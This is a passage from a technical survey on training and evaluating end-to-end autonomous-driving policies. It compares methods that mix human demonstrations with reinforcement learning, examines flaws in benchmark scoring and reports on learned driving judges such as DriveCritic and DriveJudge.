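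They also sorted 40 failures of each policy by cause. Seven of BC-SAC's failures and none of MGAIL's came from moving into another lane. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's, another vehicle hit the policy's car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. The other traffic replayed its recorded motion and could not react, so some of these collisions might not happen on a real road. The lane failures are more worrying, because they suggest that imitation did not fully convey a rule that the reward left out.

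Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, used a similar mixture for a policy that drives from camera images. They had 2,000 hours of demonstrations, and they rebuilt 4,305 risky clips from dense traffic as 3D scenes that software can render from new positions. They trained in 3,968 of these scenes and tested in the other 337. After an initial imitation stage, training alternates between reinforcement learning steps in the rebuilt scenes, using PPO, and imitation steps on the recordings. The developer chooses the ratio between them, which does the job of λ:

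| PPO steps per imitation step | Collision rate | Average distance from the human path | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 0.24 m | 3.9 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 0.27 m | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.26 m | 4.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.32 m | 5.3 |
| PPO only | 14.3% | 0.35 m | 4.2 |

All three mixtures had fewer collisions than either signal alone. The gap between ratios of four and eight is only about 12 scenes, though, and the figures for the best ratio are also RAD's main results, so luck may account for some of its lead. Forward jerk was higher with PPO than without it at every ratio, and the reward has no comfort term.

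RAD's reward penalises both collisions and straying too far from the human's position or heading, so the demonstrations influence the policy through the reward as well as through imitation. Gao and colleagues found that adding a reward to imitation was not enough by itself. They also had to guide how PPO changed the policy. When the car hits something ahead, their method shifts probability from all faster actions to all slower ones, and it adjusts steering in a similar way. Without this guidance, the collision rate was 24.9%, slightly worse than with imitation alone.

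BC-SAC used eight reward updates for each imitation update, with half the learning rate for the imitation updates. Lu and colleagues found these settings by trying many combinations. The best ratio depends on the size of each loss and on how fast each one trains the network, so a developer cannot assume that one policy's ratio will suit another.

### Human driving as an anchor for self-play

BC-SAC's imitation term covers only recorded situations, which leaves out most of the states that a learner's own mistakes create. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, apply the human signal in every state that their policy reaches. They first clone a small amount of human driving to get a weak policy, which they call the anchor, and freeze it. A new policy then learns from scratch by self-play, minimising

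L_PPO + λ × E[KL(anchor ‖ π)]

L_PPO is the reinforcement learning loss, and E averages over the states that π itself visits. The anchor supplies a human-like action in any state, much as the expert does in DAgger, but the anchor drives far worse than the finished policy.

The KL divergence here averages over the anchor's actions, so it becomes large when the policy nearly rules out something that a human might do. Suppose the anchor slows down for a merging car 70% of the time and keeps its speed 30% of the time. A policy that slows down half the time has a divergence of 0.08, while one that slows down 1% of the time has a divergence of 2.6. Swapping the two distributions, as in the penalty used for preference training, would reduce the second figure to 1.1.

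The reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. By itself, this reward would allow a car to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GigaFlow used nine separately tuned reward terms to get natural driving, while Cornelisse and colleagues rely on the anchor. Training covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor.

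They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, with all other road users replaying recorded human movements. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal without touching anything or leaving the road:

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
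| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of human driving, or about 200 nine-second clips, reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled departures from the road. The share of successful drives hardly changed, so the anchor changed the kind of failure more than the number.

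The collisions that remained were less severe. The share of at-fault collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, above which serious injuries become much more likely, was 23.3% without an anchor and 2.0% with one. Cornelisse and colleagues give no similar measure for departures from the road, so it is hard to say how much safer the policy became overall.

The anchor also corrected a side effect of discounting, which rewards a policy for reaching its goal as soon as possible, while people usually just want to arrive on time. The average drive took 38 steps (3.8 seconds) without the anchor and 64 steps (6.4 seconds) with it. The average distance between the car and the human along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. In videos of the drives, the policy with the anchor left larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way more often at junctions.

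The thirty-minute figure covers only the demonstrations. The simulated scenes also take their road maps, starting positions and goals from Waymo's recordings. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, although some of these collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed vehicle cut in abruptly.

It is also unclear how much self-play contributes. Cornelisse and colleagues trained other policies among replayed human traffic. These policies had an at-fault collision rate of only 0.2% to 0.3% in such traffic but 0.8% to 1.2% among copies of themselves, so they may have adapted to traffic that never reacts. Wang tried self-play for DriveZero's teacher and found no consistent advantage over training it as the only learning car in each scene.

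### One target distribution, then preferences

DriveDPO merges its signals before training begins. Shang and colleagues start with a fixed set of 8,192 candidate trajectories. For each scene, they give every candidate a target probability:

target ∝ Sim^0.1 × PDMS^1.0

Sim measures similarity to the human trajectory and adds up to 1 over all the candidates. With only three candidates, the calculation might look like this:

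| Candidate | Similarity | PDMS | Sim^0.1 × PDMS | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the human, but dangerous | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 6% |
| Fairly close and safe | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.798 | 48% |
| Further away and slightly better scored | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.755 | 46% |

A candidate that hits another car has a PDMS of 0, and because the scores are multiplied, it gets zero probability however similar it is. Similarity has a small exponent, so being ten times as similar raises a candidate's target by only 26%. If both exponents were 1, the three targets would be 14%, 64% and 22%.

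The similarity score is proportional to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance between the plan and the human's trajectory over all their points together. The target is therefore proportional to PDMS × e^(−d/10). If a plan has eight points and each is one metre from the human's, d is about 2.8, and the plan gets 75% of the weight it would get if it matched the human's trajectory exactly. A PDMS one third higher would offset this reduction.

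The policy learns to match the target distribution by minimising the KL divergence from the target to its own probabilities. Shang and colleagues tested each signal alone and then added a preference stage:

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
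| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preferences | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

Training on the rules alone gave the most progress but the worst collision score, even though PDMS penalises collisions heavily. Shang and colleagues explain that a policy becomes aggressive when it ignores what the human was trying to do.

The shape of the score probably contributes to this. If two plans are both safe and comfortable, raising progress from 0.8 to 0.9 raises PDMS from 0.92 to 0.96, while extra safety margin beyond the time-to-collision limit doesn't raise the score at all. The best-scored plans can therefore be very close to ones that crash. The simulator can distinguish them because it has every vehicle's exact position, but the policy has to estimate those positions from camera and LiDAR data, and a small error can turn the best plan into a collision. Human drivers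 usually leave more room than the score requires, so even a weak pull towards the human path moves the policy away from plans that nearly crash.

Merging the signals into one distribution also worked better than training the network to predict separate scores for each candidate, which gave a PDMS of 87.3.

For the preference stage, Shang and colleagues sample 1,024 candidates from the policy and apply the DPO loss to a single pair. The winner is the candidate with the highest target probability, and the loser is the one closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the policy learns to reject plans that look human but are dangerous. Using the candidate with the lowest target probability as the loser gave a PDMS of only 89.3, probably because the policy already avoided those candidates. They keep the first-stage loss and add another KL penalty to prevent the preference loss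 from moving the policy far from the merged target.

These gains were measured with PDMS, the same score used for training, and Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture every risk. They also trained and tested DriveDPO on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, where its driving score was 62.0, compared with 42.4 for VAD, an imitation policy with a different network. But DriveDPO scored lower than VAD on comfort, 26.8 to 46.0.

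### Demonstrations and comparisons as evidence

The previous methods fix the balance between human driving and rules before training. DemPref, from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, instead tries to infer the balance a particular person wants. Like the question-choosing methods described earlier, it assumes a trajectory ξ has a reward ω·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists its features and ω holds the person's unknown weights. It uses both demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about ω.

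Bayes' rule turns the demonstrations into a probability for each possible set of weights:

P(ω | demonstrations) ∝ P(ω) × Πᵢ P(ξᵢ | ω), where P(ξ | ω) ∝ exp(β_D ω·Φ(ξ))

P(ω) is the probability of ω before any evidence, and β_D measures how reliable the demonstrations are. If β_D is 0, people drive at random, so their demonstrations carry no information. Each comparison then updates these probabilities in the same way.

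For example, suppose that, before any demonstrations, an owner is equally likely to want a brisk car or a gentle one. An owner who wants a brisk car gives braking late for a junction a reward of 1 and braking early a reward of 0, and an owner who wants a gentle car does the opposite. If β_D is 1, the first owner brakes late in 73% of demonstrations and the second in 27%. One demonstration of late braking therefore raises the probability that the owner wants a brisk car from 50% to 73%, and three raise it to 95%.

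The owner then compares the two styles as a passenger and prefers early braking. If comparisons have a reliability of 2, each such answer divides the odds that the owner wants a brisk car by e², or about 7.4. The probability falls from 95% to 73% after one answer and to 27% after a second.

People do give this kind of conflicting evidence; Basu and colleagues' participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. DemPref treats such a conflict as random error, but a consistent difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven does not average out. After 30 demonstrations of late braking, it would take 15 answers in favour of early braking to return to even odds. A developer could lower β_D, but the demonstrations would then also count for less on matters where people drive the way they want to be driven.

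The program starts with the demonstrations because a single demonstration can contain information about many features, while the answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit. The program also chooses its questions based on the data it already has, so having the demonstrations first leads to better questions. The study proves that this order is the most informative under its assumptions.

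The study's experiments with people used a robot arm, so they provide no direct evidence about passengers. DemPref also needs a short list of features, whereas a policy that learns from camera images can learn behaviors that the list leaves out.

### Training in sequence or in parallel

Most driving policies learn from one signal after another. OPTED's students, for example, learn from demonstrations before they learn from a teacher. The later stage can make a policy drift from human driving or forget skills that the new signal does not test. The earlier stage also limits the later one, because the policy mostly tries manoeuvres similar to those it already knows.

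Training on both signals at once helps to prevent forgetting, but the two can push the same parameters in opposite directions. Let g₁ be the gradient of the imitation loss and g₂ the gradient of the reinforcement learning loss. A small training step of size η on their sum changes the imitation loss by about

−η(|g₁|² + g₁·g₂)

If the gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, g₁·g₂ is negative enough to make the imitation loss rise. For example, the loss rises by η when g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1). Alternating between the losses does not avoid this, because each step can partly undo the previous one.

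*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PaIR-Drive, a system that avoids conflicting gradients by training two separate networks. One network learns to copy the human trajectory. The other receives the human trajectory and learns by GRPO to improve it, for example by moving it sideways or changing its speed. When the car drives, there is no human trajectory, so the second network alters the first one's plan instead. A learned scorer then chooses among the results. A developer can reuse the second network with a new imitation policy without retraining it.

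Transfuser, an imitation policy that uses cameras and LiDAR, has a PDMS of 84.0. Further training raised this to 87.9 with GRPO and to 89.7 with PaIR-Drive. But only PaIR-Drive had a scorer to choose among plans, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from parallel training. For another policy, DiffusionDrive, the scorer alone raised PDMS from 88.1 to 90.2, while the full system reached 91.2. Lian and colleagues conclude that the scorer is not decisive, but they compare 90.2 with the 94.0 that the full system reached using a best-of-six strategy.

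PaIR-Drive's plans were also less comfortable. Transfuser's comfort score in PDMS fell from 100 to 93.1. On one of the comfort terms in EPDMS, it scored 87.7 after imitation, 89.3 after further training with GRPO and 74.2 with PaIR-Drive. The overall scores still rose because safety and progress improved.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIRL-AD*, also train two policies, but let them exchange what they learn. One copies human driving and the other learns mainly from a reward. At regular intervals, the training procedure compares their rewards. If one policy is slightly ahead, the other's parameters move towards it. If one is far ahead, its parameters replace the other's. Zheng and colleagues compared this with simpler combinations on nuScenes recordings:

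| Training | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.66 m | 0.22% |
| Reward only | 6.55 m | 4.93% |
| Imitation, then reward | 4.22 m | 4.32% |
| Both losses added | 0.76 m | 0.23% |
| Alternating losses | 0.68 m | 0.28% |
| Two policies without exchange | 0.68 m | 0.25% |
| Two policies with exchange | 0.65 m | 0.20% |

The policy trained in sequence ended up close to the one trained only on the reward, so it seems to have forgotten most of what it had learned from demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a simple reward, a basic learning algorithm and errors in the world model that predicted what would happen next. Forgetting is not inevitable, since RAD and DriveDPO both improved in a second stage while keeping an imitation loss.

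The other differences in the table are very small, and the tests are open-loop, so the results are weak evidence that exchanging parameters helps. The result is clearer in an unfamiliar city. When trained on drives in Singapore and tested in Boston, the original imitation policy had a collision rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.22% for the version trained with CoIRL-AD.

Alternating the losses slightly increased collisions in Zheng and colleagues' CoIRL-AD experiment but sharply reduced them in RAD. One possible reason is that RAD's policy learned from the results of its own actions in reconstructed scenes, while CoIRL-AD learned from recordings and predicted futures. The quality of the reward signal may therefore matter more than whether the two signals share a network.

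### What developers still set by hand

Yang and colleagues point out that developers usually tune the weights of combined rewards by hand, and that papers do not always report the rules by which one term can override another. A combined score can also rise because the policy has improved on an easy component, which hides losses elsewhere. The methods in this section all leave some settings to the developer, and these settings largely determine what happens when signals conflict:

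| Method | Some of the settings chosen by hand | How it resolves a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| BC-SAC | Update ratio, one-metre margins | Compromise in familiar scenes, mostly the reward elsewhere |
| RAD | Update ratio, allowed distance from the human path | Compromise, with a penalty for straying too far |
| Self-play with anchor | Strength of the KL penalty | Compromise in every state the policy reaches |
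| DriveDPO | Exponents of 0.1 and 1.0, PDMS threshold of 0.3 | Mostly PDMS, with similarity as a weak influence |
| DemPref | Features, reliability of each source | The source with more evidence or higher assumed reliability |
| PaIR-Drive | Types of manoeuvre, strength of the KL penalty | The plan with the best predicted score |
| CoIRL-AD | Imitation weight of 0.005, lead needed for copying | The policy with the higher reward |

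Training a separate network on each signal prevents their gradients from conflicting, but the car can still follow only one plan. PaIR-Drive uses a scorer that predicts the reward to choose the plan, so the reward usually determines the choice. CoIRL-AD's reward multiplies a collision term by closeness to the human path, so human driving influences which of its two policies wins.

A compromise works well when the signals differ in degree. If a human passes a cyclist at 1 metre and a teacher policy passes at 1.5, a policy that copies both with equal squared penalties will pass at 1.25. But if the human and the teacher pass a parked van on opposite sides, the average path goes into the van. Imitation has the same problem at forks in the road. DriveDPO avoids it by choosing one whole trajectory.

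Demonstrations are sometimes wrong. Lian and colleagues found one driver in NAVSIM's recordings on the wrong side of the road in Singapore and another turning left against a red light in Las Vegas. They collected scenes in which the human driver's EPDMS was below 80 and used PaIR-Drive to alter the human trajectories. The average score rose from 50.0 to 60.8 and the lane-keeping score from 46.2 to 66.5. The traffic-light score rose from 70.4 to 77.5, only about a quarter of the way to 100.

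Always favouring the rules would cause other problems. Recordings of human driving might show one driver crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry and another running a red light. A policy that always followed the rules could get stuck behind the lorry, while one that always copied the human would run the light. To treat the two cases differently, the developer has to supply information about the reason for each violation, such as whether the lane ahead is blocked.

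## How to tell whether a mixture of signals has worked

Training a policy on PDMS usually raises its PDMS, as it did for DriveDPO. The higher score shows that the training worked, but the car may not drive any better. To find out, a developer needs a test that measures what the training signals left out.

### What each test can show

Displacement error needs only a recording and almost no computing time. It measures how closely a policy copies the human driver, but a close copy can still drive badly, as with OPTED's camera-only student.

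NAVSIM simulates one four-second plan in each of about 12,000 test scenes. It can detect plans that hit something or leave the road, but the policy never has to continue from where its plan leads, so compounding errors don't show up. NAVSIM's second version adds a stage that restarts the policy from disturbed positions to test whether it can recover. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy still never revises a plan after making it.

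In Bench2Drive, the policy drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other traffic reacts to the policy's car. Each route is built around one difficult situation. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* lists factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that completes half the route with no infractions.

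AlpaSim, which uses reconstructed real scenes, also lets the policy's errors build up. *Lao Siji* (2026) uses an AlpaSim challenge track to test an adapted version of the driver-assistance system openpilot. In that track, the simulator runs at ten steps a second and the other road users replay their recorded movements. This can show whether a policy stays on course, but not whether it can negotiate a merge, because the other road users don't respond to it.

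The rater score in the VL-DPO tests is Waymo's Rater Feedback Score, which compares a plan with three scored reference trajectories. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that expert annotators score the references and that the one closest to the plan determines the plan's score. Suppose the references for a scene with a cyclist are waiting (9 out of 10), overtaking with plenty of room (7) and squeezing past (2). A policy that waits scores well even if the recorded driver overtook, whereas displacement error would penalise it.

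These ratings are expensive to collect, and Song and colleagues note that without a public scoring guide, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. A plan unlike any of the three references also has no human rating.

### Where open-loop and closed-loop results diverge

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for policies with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Among seven policies, displacement error did not reliably predict the driving score on Bench2Drive. The imitation policy UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest driving score, 65.9.

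PDMS was a much better guide to the driving-score ranking. Across eight policies, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. Ranking by progress alone gave 0.83, and ranking by the collision component gave only 0.45, probably because all eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. But the policies' PDMS scores ranged from 83.4 to 93.5, so the correlation is little evidence of whether PDMS can correctly rank two policies that are a point apart.

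SafeDrive was the clearest exception. It had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and ranked third on PDMS but only fifth on Bench2Drive. The study attributes this to excessive caution, which is penalised when the car drives slowly or runs out of time. However, most of the study's driving scores use a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so this explanation is uncertain. The choice of rules also has a large effect on scores. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 65.9 under the stricter version and 73.9 under the other.

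Realistic images do not remove the gap between open-loop and closed-loop performance. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three policies with nearly equal open-loop displacement errors and found that UniAD's error grew much larger when it drove in closed loop. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap for policies that generate plans by diffusion or the related method of flow matching, now the most common kind of policy.

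*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform that runs released policies in closed loop on scenes from several datasets. In difficult NAVSIM scenes, the policies drive for eight seconds and replan every half second. The driving score is the share of the route completed times the average EPDMS along the way, excluding EPDMS's own progress term.

In BridgeSim, human driving scored 91.1, while the best of the unmodified policies, openpilot, scored 64.8. DiffusionDrive has a higher PDMS on NAVSIM than LTF, a camera-only imitation policy (88.1 against 83.8), but LTF scored higher in BridgeSim (50.1 against 43.3). DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, scored 29.8 in BridgeSim. A policy with this extra training can therefore do worse than its predecessor in another simulator, though one pair of policies isn't enough to conclude that reinforcement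 learning generally makes closed-loop driving worse.

Zhao and colleagues identify two causes of the gap. First, the simulator's images look different from the training images, though they could undo much of this damage by training a network to convert image features from one kind to the other. Second, and more important in their view, open-loop training rates a whole plan, whereas a car in closed loop carries out only the beginning of each plan before making a new one. In their tests, the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the plan.

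### What the total score hides

Comfort has almost no effect on rankings in NAVSIM because nearly every policy gets close to full marks for it. In Shang and colleagues' comparison, every method scores between 99.8 and 100 on comfort, including a small network that receives only the car's own motion and no information about the road. PaIR-Drive's 93.1 is a rare exception.

Some of these policies may still be uncomfortable to ride in. NAVSIM checks one short plan, which can be smooth even if the policy switches to a different plan half a second later. In BridgeSim, where policies replan, DiffusionDrive scored 91.6 on one comfort measure and 39.0 on another, while human driving scored 99.1 and 71.4.

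Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to improve policies without retraining them. A program scores the policy's candidate plans, mainly by EPDMS, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. The driving scores rose steeply, but one of the comfort measures, which checks a plan together with the car's recent motion, collapsed:

| Policy | Driving score: before → after | Route completed: before → after | Comfort with recent motion: before → after |
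|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 52.1 → 80.9 | 70.7% → 87.1% | 92.8 → 46.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 43.3 → 67.8 | 61.3% → 82.5% | 91.6 → 36.2 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 → 61.5 | 45.9% → 77.9% | 71.4 → 26.2 |

Route completion multiplies the whole driving score, while this comfort measure is only one of several terms that are averaged, so the total rises even as the ride gets rougher. The program also chose plans using much the same score that the test used to evaluate them.

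DriveDPO seems to show a similar trade-off on Bench2Drive, where it beats VAD on driving score but trails it on comfort, 26.8 to 46.0. But Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The score is the share of one-second segments in which the car stays within limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. Errors in the code, such as comparing degrees with limits in radians, make almost all real driving fail, while a stationary car always passes. A car that drives for 20 seconds and then gets stuck for 80 could therefore score 80% for comfort.

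They reran eight policies and corrected the errors. They also divided each route by distance instead of time, so that a stationary car gains nothing:

| Policy | Driving score | Time standing still | Original comfort | Corrected comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.6 | 20% | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| TFv6 | 94.5 | 20% | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SimLingo | 87.7 | 32% | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.2 | 7% | 7.8 | 50.3 |
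| CaRL | 81.8 | 25% | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Orion | 75.3 | 23% | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| VAD | 46.2 | 48% | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 37.6 | 46% | 39.3 | 72.9 |

The correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97 with the original comfort measure and 0.06 with the corrected one. VAD's comfort score of 46 therefore mostly reflects the 48% of the time it spent stationary. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did not rerun DriveDPO, so these figures don't show whether VAD or DriveDPO gives the smoother ride.

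With the corrected measure, policies that drove faster relative to the surrounding traffic were less comfortable. After allowing for speed, there was no clear relationship between comfort and driving score, although eight policies are too few to rule out a weak one. CaRL had the smoothest ride for its speed, even though its reward set only loose limits on comfort.

### How close the leading scores are

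Many of the best policies now have very similar scores. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive has a PDMS of 91.6, SparseDriveV2 92.0 and DriveSuprim 93.5. DriveZero scores 95.3, which is above the human drivers' 94.8. In the October 2026 results for Bench2Drive, TFv6, the student from *LEAD*, is only 2.1 points behind the rule-based PDM-Lite.

Small differences in driving score can come from chance. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a single policy's score can vary by about 5 points between runs with different random seeds. In the published results, SparseDriveV2 leads SimLingo by 89.2 to 86.0, but when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran both, SimLingo led by 87.7 to 87.2. The two policies differ much more in corrected comfort score, with 50.3 for SparseDriveV2 and 25.9 for SimLingo.

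The test software can also do some of the driving. Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the policy's steering and heads for the next point on the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues turned off this override on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. With the default controller, a program that drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres a second, without using its sensors, scored 48.6. UniAD's original score on those routes was therefore little evidence that it could drive. Of the eight policies, the problem affects only UniAD and VAD, because only they used this controller.

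### DriveCritic: one expert's choices between two paths

Rule scores don't seem to be a good measure of driving quality, because skilled human drivers should get nearly perfect ones and don't. Song and colleagues found that the human trajectories in NAVSIM's test set had an average EPDMS of only 0.90. The trajectories scored close to 1 on the safety terms but 0.87 on both lane keeping and progress.

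Some of these lost points reflect good judgement. Suppose a driver moves out of the lane for a few seconds to pass a stopped van. Under EPDMS, the driver fails lane keeping and loses 2 of the 16 weighted points. A plan that stays in the lane and makes 20% less of the available progress loses only 1 point, so it scores higher. Passing the van scores higher only if staying in the lane means losing more than 40% of the available progress.

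To study such cases, Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs, each with the human trajectory and an alternative from a fixed collection. In some pairs, one trajectory kept to the lane and the other made more progress. In the rest, the two differed only in progress, and the human had made less. The main author, who had more than five years of experience in autonomous driving research, labelled all 1,166 test pairs in random order. They followed a written guideline, refined along the way, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous.

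The annotator preferred the human path in 92% of the lane-keeping pairs and 60% of the progress pairs. EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of all test pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Song and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which EPDMS was likely to fail, so this result does not mean that it is wrong about most driving. Every progress pair was constructed so that the alternative had the higher EPDMS, which meant that EPDMS could agree with the annotator only when the annotator rejected the human path.

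Song and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to make the same choices. It receives camera images, an overhead map with both paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the lane-keeping and progress scores. To label the training pairs, they assumed that the human path was better in every lane-keeping pair and used GPT-5 to judge the progress pairs. They trained the model first on 1,100 examples with written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices.

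The trained model, DriveCritic, agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 given the same instructions and 64.8% for a conventional classifier. But always choosing the human path would have given 78.2%. DriveCritic is not told which path is the human's, so its result is still an achievement. However, it could have partly learned to recognise paths that look human, since more than half of its training labels were assigned by assuming that the human path is better.

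DriveCritic's choice changed in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether other experts would agree with their annotator.

### DriveJudge: deciding which rules apply

*DriveJudge* uses a vision-language model to label each of seven criteria, such as lane keeping, collisions and comfort, as useful or questionable in a given scene. Ordinary code measures the criteria and calculates a score from the useful ones. For example, when a car moves into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone, EPDMS penalises it heavily, while DriveJudge ignores the lane rules and gives it a full score.

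DriveJudge, from NVIDIA, looked for recordings in which human drivers got low rule scores. Annotators watched 10,732 segments, decided whether the driving was reasonable in context and wrote a short justification. The paper split these segments into 33,577 two-second samples, 15.3% of which showed unreasonable driving. If a driver had broken a rule but the annotators found the driving reasonable, the training label marked that rule as irrelevant.

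The team tested the judge on 1,083 samples, including more failures than usual (23.3%). It also used the 862 unambiguous pairs from DriveCritic's test set:

| Method | Chance of scoring a reasonable sample above an unreasonable one | Agreement on preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Displacement error | not applicable | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | not tested | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% | 82.8% |

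DriveJudge was clearly better than EPDMS at both tasks, but its advantage looks smaller when it has to make a yes-or-no decision. With its best threshold, it classified 84.0% of the samples correctly, while calling every sample reasonable would have given 76.7%. On the path pairs, DriveJudge scored 82.8%. Displacement error scored 70.5% by always picking the human path, which has an error of zero, so 70.5% is the fair baseline for DriveJudge rather than the 50% expected from guessing.

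Most of the agreement on path pairs came from training on similar pairs. For the smaller version of DriveJudge, agreement was 58.8% after it learned from the annotators' judgements and 80.6% after reinforcement learning on DriveCritic's training pairs. How well it would match other people's preferences, or judge other kinds of disagreement, is unknown.

The team also scored eight versions of three leading planners on NAVSIM's ordinary test scenes. Their EPDMS ranged from 0.818 to 0.865 and their DriveJudge scores from 0.882 to 0.924. The team thinks these small differences may mean the benchmark is close to saturation. Every policy's DriveJudge score was about 0.06 higher than its EPDMS, and the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent policies. DriveJudge is therefore more useful for deciding whether unusual driving was reasonable than for ranking policies on routine scenes.

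### What happens when a judge becomes a reward

DriveCritic suggests training policies on preference pairs from its judge, using a method such as DPO, and DriveJudge suggests using its judge's output as a reward. Neither paper tests this. A judge that is right about 80% of the time could still be a useful training signal, especially where the existing rule score does worse than chance.

Like any learned critic, though, a judge makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, as may have happened with Gen-Drive's reward model. The test pairs contain only human paths and alternatives from a fixed collection, so the judge may rate the new paths that a policy keeps producing during training less accurately.

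DriveJudge has a particular weakness here, because its decision about a rule can change the score completely. For collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction, the score is multiplied by

g × s + (1 − g)

where s is the rule's score and g is 1 if the judge considers the rule relevant and 0 if it does not. Suppose a plan enters the opposite lane and s is 0. If g is 1, the whole score is 0. If g is 0, the factor is 1 and the violation costs nothing. The judge's images show the planned path as well as the road, so a policy might learn to plan paths that look like a justified detour.

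A developer could reduce this risk by always applying the collision rule and letting the judge set aside only rules such as lane keeping. Once the judge has supplied the reward, its higher scores are not independent evidence of better driving, so people would also need to label new trajectories from the trained policy. The judge's agreement with people on older trajectories might not hold for the new ones.

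### What to report

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* recommends publishing the component scores alongside the total. Developers should also publish the weights, so that a reader who cares more about comfort can see whether the ranking would change. To recalculate the total correctly, readers need the scores for every scene as well as the averages. Putting DriveDPO's average component scores into the PDMS formula gives 88.2, but its actual PDMS is 90.0, because the formula applies to each scene separately and failures often occur in the same scene. The gap of 1.8 points is almost as large as DriveDPO's lead of 1.9 over DiffusionDrive.

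Component scores also make errors easier to find. After Zhao and colleagues' adaptation, RAP has an average EPDMS of 91.7 but a road-keeping score of 90.1. The road-keeping score multiplies the rest of EPDMS, so EPDMS should not be higher than it. Either the two averages were calculated differently or one of the figures is wrong.

Repeated runs show how much of a lead could be luck. Suppose a policy's driving score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The difference between single runs of two equally good policies then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence that one policy is better. With eight runs of each policy, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 1 point.

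Reporting only the best run is misleading because, with the same spread, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the policy's true average. *Lao Siji* reports choosing the training recipe, the rules for running the policy and the submitted seed on the same set of scenes, which it therefore calls a development set. A result on scenes not used for these choices would be stronger evidence.

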